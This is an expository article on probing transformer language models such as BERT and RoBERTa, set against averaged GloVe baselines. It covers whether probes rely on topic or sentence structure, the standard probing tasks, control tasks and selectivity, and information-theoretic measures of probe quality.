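# Probing transformer language models for reliance on topic rather than sentence structure

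## Embeddings, probes and the two kinds of information in a sentence

Probing is a method for finding out what a language model's internal numbers record about a text. A transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, converts each sentence into long lists of numbers, or vectors, called embeddings before it produces any output. To test whether the embeddings record some property of a sentence, such as its length, tense or use of an idiom, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that property from the embeddings alone. If the probe does well on new sentences, the embeddings must contain something that correlates with the property.

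*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, places the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019. Researchers in those years catalogued many linguistic facts that a probe could extract from a network. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) became the standard models to study. Both are small and old by 2026 standards, and results on them are now part of the field's history, but the difficulty they exposed remains. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude when they find information in a network. A sentence conveys some information through its choice of words and some through their arrangement, and a probe can often succeed using the words alone.

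### From a sentence to a vector

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT at Google. The smaller of its two main versions, BERT-base, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. It represents each position in the text as a vector of 768 numbers.

The model first splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, but rarer words may be broken into parts, such as "flight" and "less" for "flightless". For each piece, the model looks up a learned vector, then adds a second vector that marks the piece's position and a third that marks which of two input passages it belongs to. At this stage, the word "bank" has the same learned vector in every sentence.

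The 12 layers then change these vectors in turn. For each position, a mechanism called self-attention computes weights over all positions in the text, to the left and to the right, and mixes their contents in those proportions. A small network then transforms the mixture into a new 768-number vector for each piece, which is the input to the next layer. The vectors for "bank" in "the river bank flooded" and "the bank raised its rates" diverge because different neighbours contribute to them. A sentence of ten pieces has ten vectors at every layer, and the same piece has a different vector in each layer.

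A probe that classifies whole sentences needs one vector per sentence. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, a study of how far BERT and RoBERTa rely on topic, take the average at each layer:

sentence vector = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of the n word pieces, and the average again has 768 numbers. An alternative is the vector of a special marker that BERT places before every text and uses for classification. Devlin and colleagues caution that this vector does not meaningfully summarize the sentence without further training on a particular task.

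A sentence vector made by averaging BERT's output vectors can still reflect word order. Position vectors make the input for "dog" in first place differ from the input for "dog" in third place, and self-attention spreads that difference to the other words' vectors before they are averaged. Two sentences with the same words in a different order can therefore have different sentence vectors.

### What masked-word prediction teaches

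BERT learns its parameters by predicting words in text, which requires no human labels. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, and the model has to recover them from the rest. Devlin and colleagues give the example of "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the chosen word. The program replaces the chosen word with a blank marker in 80% of cases and with a random word in 10% ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged in the remaining 10%. Because the model has no indication of which words are genuine, it has to keep a context-based representation of every word. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability that the model gives the original word.

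Topic and sentence structure both help a model predict a missing word. In "the surgeon handed the ___ to the nurse", the words "surgeon" and "nurse" make "scalpel" more likely than "trombone", and they would do so in any order. The position of "the" right before the gap indicates that the missing word is a noun. Training favors whatever lowers the penalty, so it doesn't guarantee any particular balance between the two kinds of information.

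BERT also learned a second task, next-sentence prediction. Half of its training examples paired a passage with the one that followed it, the other half paired a passage with a random one from the corpus, and the model had to distinguish the two kinds of pair. A random passage will usually be about a different subject, so comparing topics is one plausible way to do the task.

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but dropped this second task. They also trained on over 160 gigabytes of text (BERT used 16), chose new words to mask each time a sentence was repeated, processed far more text before each update to the model's weights, and enlarged the vocabulary to about 50,000 pieces. Their best-known results come from a 24-layer model, but probing studies such as Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's often use the base version, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers,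 like BERT-base.

The two teams disagreed about next-sentence prediction. Devlin and colleagues reported that removing it hurt performance on several benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found that scores stayed about the same or improved slightly without it, and suggested that the earlier experiment may have removed the task but kept the paired passages as input. RoBERTa is attractive for probing because it was trained only to predict masked words. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher reason that it might therefore focus more on which words occur together. A difference between the two models is weak evidence for that idea, because the amount of training text and the other changes could also produce it.

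### GloVe, a baseline without word order

To judge how much of a score comes from word choice alone, a researcher needs an embedding that cannot hold information about how the words are arranged. GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) serves this purpose because it assigns each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word appears in.

The vectors are computed from counts X_ij, the number of times word j occurs within a set window around word i in a large body of text. When Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained the vectors on newer text for *A New Pair of GloVes*, they used a symmetric window of ten words. Pennington and colleagues use "ice" and "steam" to show that these counts carry information about meaning. In their six-billion-word corpus, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. The ratio was close to one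 for "water" (1.36), which goes with both, and for "fashion" (0.96), which goes with neither.

Training looks for vectors that reproduce these counts. Each word i has a vector w_i, a second vector c_i for its role as a neighbour, and two single numbers a_i and b_i that absorb how common it is. The procedure adjusts them until, for every pair that occurs together,

w_i · c_j + a_i + b_j ≈ log X_ij

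where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Errors on rare pairs count for less, because a handful of co-occurrences may be chance, and the weight stops rising once a pair has occurred 100 times, so that very common pairs do not swamp the rest. Words with similar company end up with similar vectors. The Stanford NLP Group, on its GloVe project page, lists "frogs", "toad" and "litoria", a genus of tree frogs, among the nearest neighbours of "frog".

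A sentence vector is again an average, and here order disappears completely. Suppose that the vectors had two numbers each instead of the usual 50 to 300, with "dog" at (2, 1), "bites" at (0, 5) and "man" at (4, 0). Then:

- "dog bites man" gives [(2, 1) + (0, 5) + (4, 0)] / 3 = (2, 2)
- "man bites dog" gives [(4, 0) + (0, 5) + (2, 1)] / 3 = (2, 2)

Addition gives the same total in any order, so no probe, however powerful, can separate the two sentences from their averaged GloVe vectors.

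Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher treat averaged GloVe as an embedding that holds mainly topic information. This assumption is safe for word order, which averaging discards, but less safe for grammar in general. Pennington and colleagues tested their GloVe vectors on analogies, some about facts ("Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?") and some about grammatical form (of the type "walk is to walked as jump is to what?"). Using 300-dimensional vectors trained on six billion words, they correctly answered 77.4% of the first type and 67.0% of the second. A fixed word vector can therefore encode that a word is past tense or plural, and some of this information may survive averaging. When BERT beats GloVe on a task, it may be because BERT encodes how the words are arranged, but it may also be because BERT represents individual words better.

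### How a probe works

A probing task is a set of sentences with labels, such as "past" or "present". The researcher runs every sentence through the language model and stores the averaged vector from one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the vectors and their labels, and scores it on the rest. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the model the property is easiest to recover.

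Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher use a probe with one hidden layer. It computes weighted sums of the 768 inputs, sets the negative sums to zero, and combines the rest into a score for each label. This lets the probe detect information spread across many of the inputs. It also lets the probe learn the task itself, which is why probing studies need controls such as tasks with random labels.

Training a probe changes only the probe's parameters, and the language model stays frozen. BERT is usually fine-tuned instead, which means training all of its parameters on the labelled data. A fine-tuned model may perform well, but its embeddings also reflect what it learned from the new labels, so its score no longer shows what they contained after pre-training. Frozen embeddings contain enough information for probing. When Devlin and colleagues trained a separate network to find names of people, places and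 organisations in text, frozen vectors from BERT-base's last four layers gave an F1 score (a combined measure of missed names and false alarms) of 96.1, against 96.4 for fine-tuning. The input vectors, before any layer had mixed in the context, gave 91.0.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure when one label dominates. After filtering, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's idiom dataset contains 2,016 idiomatic sentences and 550 literal ones, so a classifier that always answers "idiomatic" is right 79% of the time. They instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

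Suppose a probe gives three idiomatic sentences the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two literal sentences 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one idiomatic and one literal sentence, the idiomatic sentence scores higher in five, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1. A classifier that gives every sentence the same score has an AUC of 0.5, the value for guessing, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half.

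### Topic, vocabulary and structure

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher understand a topic as a coherent group of things in the world that people tend to mention together. The topic signal in a sentence is therefore the information about which words tend to occur together, regardless of their order. Structural information concerns word order and the grammatical relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of the verb and which clause depends on which. Vocabulary, the particular words and word forms in the sentence, overlaps with both. Invented pairs of sentences help to distinguish the three.

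| Sentence pair | Topic | Vocabulary | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog chased the cat" / "The cat chased the dog" | Same | Same | Subject and object trade places |
| "The dog chased the cat" / "The bank approved the loan" | Different | Only "the" in common | Same |
| "The surgeon examined the patient" / "The doctor treated the illness" | Same | Only "the" in common | Same |
| "The committee approves the budget" / "The committee approved the budget" | Same | One word form differs | Same order and relations |

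Averaged GloVe vectors are identical for the first pair, so any probe that tells those two sentences apart must have access to structure. The last pair differs in tense, which is a grammatical property, but a probe can detect it from the ending of a single verb, with no access to word order or syntax. Information that is not about topic is therefore not always structural, even when it is grammatical.

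The three are also correlated in ordinary text. Recipes are full of commands ("chop the onions") and news reports are full of statements. If a researcher tests whether a probe can distinguish commands from statements, but takes the commands from cookbooks and the statements from newspapers, a probe that responds only to kitchen words will score almost perfectly. It will fail on "sign the form", a command with no kitchen words, and on "the onions burned", a statement with one.

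The kitchen words are a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the current data but is not the property of interest and fails when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes shortcuts more generally as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. Held-out sentences from the same cookbooks and newspapers would not expose the problem, because the cue works there too. Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on the claim being tested. Talk of fraud and regulators near "blow the whistle" is good evidence that the phrase is an idiom, but a probe that relies on it gives no support to the claim that BERT represents the syntax of idioms.

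An AUC of 0.9 could come from topic, from a telltale word form or from the relations between the words, and the score alone doesn't show which of these the probe used. To find out, a researcher has to change the information available to the probe, for example by testing it on topics that were absent from its training data.

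## The standard probing tasks and the cues that can solve them

Many probing studies of BERT draw on ten tasks that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *What you can cram into a single vector*. They wanted tasks simple enough that a good score would be easy to interpret. They also tried to rule out giveaways such as sentence length and individual words, but their controls removed only some of these cues. Their baselines show how well a probe can do on each task without information about word order.

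The sentences are 5 to 28 words long and come from the Toronto Book Corpus, a large collection of books. The grammatical labels that some tasks need come from an automatic parser, a program that assigns each sentence a grammatical tree. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 each for validation and testing, with roughly equal numbers for each label. Probing needs far less data. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) reuses seven of the tasks with 1,200 sentences per label, about 1% of the original data.

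### The ten tasks

Two tasks test surface properties. In the sentence length task, the probe predicts which of six equal-width ranges contains the sentence's word count. "The dog barked at the postman" has six words and falls in the shortest range, and counting words is enough to solve the task. In the word content task, the probe predicts which of 1,000 mid-frequency words a sentence contains. Each sentence contains exactly one of them, so if "lantern" is on the list, the answer for "She lit the lantern and waited" is "lantern". This task is meant to test for vocabulary, so using vocabulary is not a shortcut.

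Three tasks are meant to test syntax:

- Bigram shift asks whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words, as in "What you are doing out there?" Half of the sentences are intact. The cheapest cue is an unlikely pair of neighbours.
- Tree depth asks for the longest path from the top of the parse tree to a word, from 5 to 12. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences in a way that breaks this link. One 22-token sentence, ending "my past, my fears, and my thoughts were my business", has a depth of only 5. Words that open embedded clauses, such as "which", could still give the depth away.
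- Top constituents asks for the sequence of phrases directly below the top of the tree. "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" is an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. There are 19 common sequences and a class for all others, in equal numbers. Question words are a cue, because some of the sequences occur only in questions.

Conneau and colleagues call the other five tasks semantic, though they concede that the boundary with syntax is somewhat arbitrary:

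- Tense asks whether the main verb is past or present ("The committee approved the budget" is past). No target verb form occurs in both the training and the test data. Other verbs in the sentence are the cheapest cue.
- Subject number and object number ask whether the main clause's subject or direct object is singular or plural. In "The dogs chased the cat", the subject is plural and the object singular. The same rule keeps target words apart, and the other nouns are the cheapest cue.
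- Odd-word-out (SOMO) asks whether a random noun or verb has given way to another, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". The new word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as frequent as the original pairs, so rare pairs are no help. A word that does not fit the topic may be.
- Coordination inversion asks whether two joined clauses have traded places: "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories." The data are balanced for clause length, and no sentence appears in both versions. Both orders use the same words, so vocabulary offers almost no cue.

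### How far the baselines get

Conneau and colleagues ran several classifiers with little or no information about sentence structure. One received only the sentence's length. Others used naive Bayes, which adds up how strongly each word, or each pair of neighbouring words, points to each label. The strongest baseline was a probe on averaged fastText vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector. GloVe vectors, which are also fixed for each word, gave similar results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

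| Task | Most common label | Length only | Naive Bayes, words | Naive Bayes, word pairs | Averaged vectors | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 100.0 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 66.6 | 100.0 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 100.0 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 37.1 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| Bigram shift | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 50.8 | 98.0 |
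| Tense | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 82.1 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Odd-word-out | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 54.2 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 85.0 |

Apart from the two surface tasks, averaged vectors fully solve the tense task and come within seven points of the ceiling on subject and object number. They score at or near chance on bigram shift, odd-word-out and coordination inversion.

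The tense score can exceed the ceiling because the ceiling is only an estimate of how often the parser's labels are right. One author checked 200 sentences per task, so the estimate could be off by about five points either way. A classifier can also exceed the ceiling by learning the parser's mistakes. Conneau and colleagues trained an encoder to produce the same parser's trees, and it beat the ceiling on most of the tasks that use that parser's labels.

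On the odd-word-out task, a recurrent network with random weights, applied to the fastText vectors, scored 73.3%, almost as high as the best trained encoder (73.6%). A high score on this task therefore need not reflect anything an encoder learned about meaning. Conneau and colleagues suspected some bias in the recurrent network's design but did not identify it.

### Reading tense without parsing

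As the GloVe analogies showed, fixed word vectors can encode tense. Suppose one number in each word's vector is 1 for past forms, −1 for present forms and 0 for all other words. When the word vectors in "The committee approved the budget" are averaged, that number is 1/5. With "approves" it is −1/5. A probe can learn from other verbs that a positive value means past, and then classify both sentences correctly without locating the main verb. Keeping "approved" out of the probe's training data does not prevent this.

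The method fails on "The man who lives upstairs and keeps bees complained". The two present-tense verbs bring the average to −1/9, although the main verb is past. Such sentences are rare in the test data. Conneau and colleagues found that the main verb's tense matched the majority tense of the sentence in 95.2% of cases. Counting past and present verbs would therefore be right about 95% of the time, while their best encoder reached 91.5%, so a tense score of 90% is no evidence that an embedding distinguishes the main verb from the others.

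The majority rule is less accurate for number, where it would be right for 75.9% of subjects and 78.7% of objects. Averaged vectors give higher accuracy for both, so they must contain another cue.

### How the norm reveals sentence length

Probes can partly recover a sentence's length from the average of its word vectors, even though averaging divides by the number of words. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) sorted Wikipedia sentences into eight length ranges. Probes on averaged word vectors scored between 45% and 65%, compared with 20.1% for always choosing the most common range. Because long sentences might use different words from short ones, the researchers also replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy fell only slightly.

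They traced much of the effect to the norm, which is the distance of a vector from the origin (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Each entry is positive for some words and negative for others. When a sentence has many words, these values largely cancel in the average, which pulls the vector towards the origin. For words drawn independently, the standard formula for the variance of an average gives

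expected squared norm = ‖m‖² + s²/n

where n is the number of words, m is the mean of all word vectors and s² is the average squared distance of a word vector from m. If m is zero and s is 10, the typical norm is about 10/√n, which is 5 for 4 words, 2.5 for 16 and 1.25 for 64. The norm changes less and less as sentences grow, and Adi and colleagues did see a stronger relationship among short sentences.

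Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested how much a probe gains from the norm. They first trained a probe on unaltered sentence vectors. Next, they replaced each vector with random numbers scaled to the original norm, so that only the norm survived. They also did the reverse, keeping each vector's direction and giving it a random norm, and finally randomized both. They trained and scored each version 50 times. The results for sentence length, as AUC, were:

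| Information left in the vector | GloVe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and norm | 0.948 | 0.973 |
| Direction only | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| Norm only | 0.548 | 0.505 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.500 |

GloVe's norm carries information about sentence length, but a probe hardly needs it. The 0.548 may understate how much information the norm contains, because the probe has to compute the norm from 300 random numbers. The direction can also reveal length, because if m is not zero, the averages for long sentences lie close to m and point in nearly the same direction, while those for short sentences scatter around it.

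The norm of a BERT embedding carries almost no information about sentence length. Klubička and Kelleher point out that BERT's values are not centred on zero, so the cancellation argument does not apply. In the formula, ‖m‖² then outweighs the term that depends on n. Length can also enter the embedding through BERT's position vectors.

The norm can reflect other properties too. In BERT, sentences with swapped or out-of-place words tend to have smaller norms, and a probe given only the norm reached 0.556 on bigram shift and 0.527 on odd-word-out. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, 2023) reported conflicting results for idioms. Vocabulary also affects the norm. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) showed that a word's fixed vector has a larger norm when the frequencies of the words around it differ more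 from their frequencies in the language overall.

### BERT's scores, layer by layer

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran the ten tasks on every layer of BERT-base. They represented each sentence by the vector of the special marker at the start of the text rather than the average of the token vectors. The table compares their accuracies with those of the averaged fastText vectors from Conneau and colleagues.

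| Task | Best BERT layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at layer 12 | Averaged fastText vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 | 66.6 |
| Word content | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 | 91.6 |
| Tree depth | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 | 37.1 |
| Top constituents | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Bigram shift | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 50.8 |
| Tense | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| Subject number | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 82.1 |
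| Object number | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Odd-word-out | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 54.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 54.8 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT holds surface information in its lower layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. The claim about surface information is well supported. Training even makes sentence length harder to recover at layer 12, where the trained model scored 21 points below a copy with random weights. The claim about semantics is weaker. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, points out that only one semantic task peaked at the last layer, while three others peaked near the middle and then declined. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) used a different set of tasks and found a consistent order from syntax to semantics in aggregate, though individual sentences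 could depart from it.

The comparison with averaged vectors is more useful for separating topic from structure than the order of the layers. BERT's best layer beats averaged vectors by less than one point on tense and about four on tree depth, but by 36 on bigram shift and 24 on coordination inversion. Klubička and Kelleher found a similar split when they used the same type of probe on GloVe and BERT. GloVe scored 0.780 on tree depth and BERT's last layer 0.775, while on bigram shift they scored 0.502 and 0.938. A probe may therefore score well on a task labelled "syntactic" without using syntax, and bigram shift needs only local word order. When Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher reused these tasks to test probes on unfamiliar topics, they found that the tasks least sensitive to topic were also relatively hard for BERT and RoBERTa.

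Jawahar and colleagues also had a probe predict whether a hidden verb was singular or plural, a task in which nearby words can mislead it. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular "cabinet" comes between the plural subject and its verb. With no such noun between them, layer 1 scored 90.9% and layer 8 scored 95.7%. One misleading noun reduced these scores to 40.4% and 75.7%. Since guessing between two labels gives about 50%, the probe on layer 1 was probably relying on the wrong noun. Layer 8's much higher score is evidence of some structural information, but with four misleading nouns, no layer exceeded 49%.

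In a further experiment, they approximated BERT's sentence vectors by combining word vectors with information about each word's position in the sentence. Using positions in a parse tree gave the best fit at most layers. At layer 12, real parse trees gave an error of 0.0278, only about a fifth lower than random trees (0.0340) or no position information (0.0348).

### Later task suites

The largest successor is Holmes, which Waldis and colleagues released in 2024. Its shorter version, FlashHolmes, has nearly 200 probing datasets that cover morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) applies it to small and large language models and to compressed versions that store their parameters at lower precision.

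FlashHolmes reuses some tasks from Conneau and colleagues and material from *BLiMP*, a collection of 67 datasets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The two sentences in a pair differ as little as possible, but only one is grammatically acceptable. They therefore have nearly the same topic, which can do little to separate the labels, although a single word form still might.

Much of the recent work on large models tests their output instead of their embeddings. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) uses existing benchmarks to compare linguistic competence with factual knowledge in models of 135 million to 32 billion parameters, and cautions that the two are hard to separate because communication relies on shared knowledge of the world. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) also reviews only tests that prompt a model, and distinguishes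 them from Holmes, which tests internal embeddings. A correct answer to a prompt shows that a model can use some information about language, but not whether that information is in a particular layer or whether a probe could recover it from word choice alone.

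## What a probe's score measures

A probe can score well because a language model's embeddings make a property easy to read. It can also score well because it had enough training examples to learn the task by itself, or because the dataset contains an easier cue that correlates with the label. To tell these explanations apart, researchers replace one part of the experiment (the labels, the model's trained weights or the vectors) and check how far the score falls.

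Even with good controls, a high score shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. Barez and colleagues cite Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing classifiers for the criticism that high accuracy does not show that a property is causally relevant. To find out whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing it from the embeddings. A low score is also inconclusive, because the probe may be too weak to detect information that is present.

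### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the vector of one word in a sentence and chooses among 45 tags, such as noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag in every sentence. If "dog" drew the tag for verbs, every "dog" in the training and test data counted as a verb. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the mix of labels stayed similar.

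These tags have no connection with grammar. To predict them, a probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag. Hewitt and Liang subtract the resulting score:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a test set has 1,000 words, 950 of which also occur in the training data. A probe that has memorised every training word's random tag gets those 950 right, and a few of the other 50 by chance, so the ceiling on the control task is a little over 95%. A probe that gets 960 real tags and 900 random tags right has a selectivity of 6 points, while one that gets 955 and 700 right has a selectivity of 25.5 points. Their accuracies on the real tags are almost equal, but the first probe is much better at memorising words, so its score is weaker evidence about the embeddings.

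Hewitt and Liang found a gap of this kind on ELMo, a 2018 model that uses recurrent networks instead of self-attention. The table gives percentages for ELMo's first contextual layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. A second hidden layer changed little. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights and using fewer training sentences all made the probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably make probes more selective.

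The simplest probe is not always the best choice. In a second task, probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task attached each word type to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe, which compares pairs of vectors without a hidden layer, was more selective (6.6) but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang infer that the bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntactic trees.

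Selectivity can also favor a different layer than accuracy does. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily in the first layer, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore reflect word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

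### When two controls disagree

In one case, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, got conflicting results from control tasks and another test. They studied GPT-2, a transformer that predicts the next word, using two ordinary probes and one with no separate classifier. This prompting probe gives GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to classify, and takes the label from the model's prediction of the next token. Training changes only a prefix of artificial token vectors.

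The researchers ran Hewitt and Liang's control task on all three probes. They also tested each probe on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, where a probe that learns little by itself should do badly. All figures are percentages for part-of-speech tagging.

| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random-weight GPT-2, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |
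| With hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |

The linear probe does better than the one with hidden layers on both tests. The prompting probe ranks worst on one test because it has the lowest selectivity, and best on the other because it has the lowest score on the random-weight model, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag.

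Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the random-weight model. Accuracy on the random tags fell to 35.76% for the linear probe, 45.71% for the probe with hidden layers and 7.66% for prompting. The control task therefore measures more than a probe's capacity to memorise, because the score also depends on the model that supplied the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's figures also vary with the embeddings, but in the other direction. Their linear probe learned random tags better from an untrained network (75.7%) than from ELMo's second layer (65.2%), though the untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

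The random-weight test also has a weakness, because a prefix can only act through GPT-2's layers. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in random weights may prevent the prefix from learning the task, so the prompting probe's 13.14% might reflect an unusable network rather than a probe with little capacity to learn. Neither test measures the probe alone. Selectivity describes a probe and an embedding together, so it is most informative when one of the two stays fixed.

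### Counting the bits

Accuracy measures how well a probe does at the end of training, but not how much data or how complicated a rule it needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that includes this effort. In its setup, a sender has the embeddings and the labels, and a receiver has only the embeddings. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If a shared probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is zero bits when p is 1, one bit when p is one half, and many bits when p is close to 0, as in a confident mistake.

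The receiver does not start with a trained probe, so the total has to include the cost of obtaining one. The online code does this by sending the labels in blocks. The first block of t₁ labels goes without any prediction, at log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With S blocks, the total is

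L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and yᵢ₊₁ and xᵢ₊₁ are the labels and embeddings of the next block.

Suppose there are 16 sentences and four possible labels, and two embeddings give the following costs in bits per label:

| Sentences | Embedding A | Embedding B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5–8 | 0.5 | 1 |
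| 9–16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total bits | 10 | 14 |

Without predictions, the labels would take 32 bits to encode, so the probe on A compresses them by a factor of 3.2 and the probe on B by 2.3. Both probes end up giving the correct label a probability of about 0.84, but the one on A reached that probability with fewer examples.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo with this code. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before any context enters.

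| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousands of bits, real tags | Thousands of bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. When the researchers varied the probe's size and depth, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, but the code length was always shorter for the real ones.

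They also tried a variational code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly, using more bits for weights that need more precision. Training removes units that save fewer bits in encoding the tags than they take to transmit. It left 33 to 75 units in each of the probe's upper two layers for the real tags, and 137 to 481 for the random ones. The variational and online estimates agreed closely in these experiments, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work by Blier and Ollivier in which the variational code often gave much looser estimates. The online code is also easier to apply, since it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data.

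Description length helps show how much the probe has to learn, but a short description length doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut is often the easiest rule to learn. In the cookbook example, a probe could learn to rely on kitchen words from a few sentences, and its description length would be short.

### Can an embedding hold more than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to restraining probes at all. If the aim is to find out how much information an embedding holds about a label, they argued, the natural quantity is the mutual information:

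I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label and R the embedding. H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected loss per label on new data, measured in bits, cannot be lower than it. With two equally common labels, H(T) is one bit. If a probe's loss averages 0.4 bits per label, the embedding contains at least 0.6 bits of information about the label. A better probe that averages 0.25 bits raises that minimum to 0.75, so the best probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the embedding encoding the property.

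The same framework has an awkward consequence. By the data-processing inequality, no fixed function f can add information about a label to its input S:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

BERT computes its embeddings from the sentence, so they cannot hold more information about the sentence's syntax than the sentence itself does. If every sentence has different embeddings, they hold exactly as much, because the embeddings then determine the sentence. This is also true of an untrained network with random weights, as long as it gives each sentence different vectors. Averaged GloVe vectors can hold less, because they discard word order. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing may not be well grounded as a way to measure the amount of information, and that the field needed a formal definition of ease of extraction.

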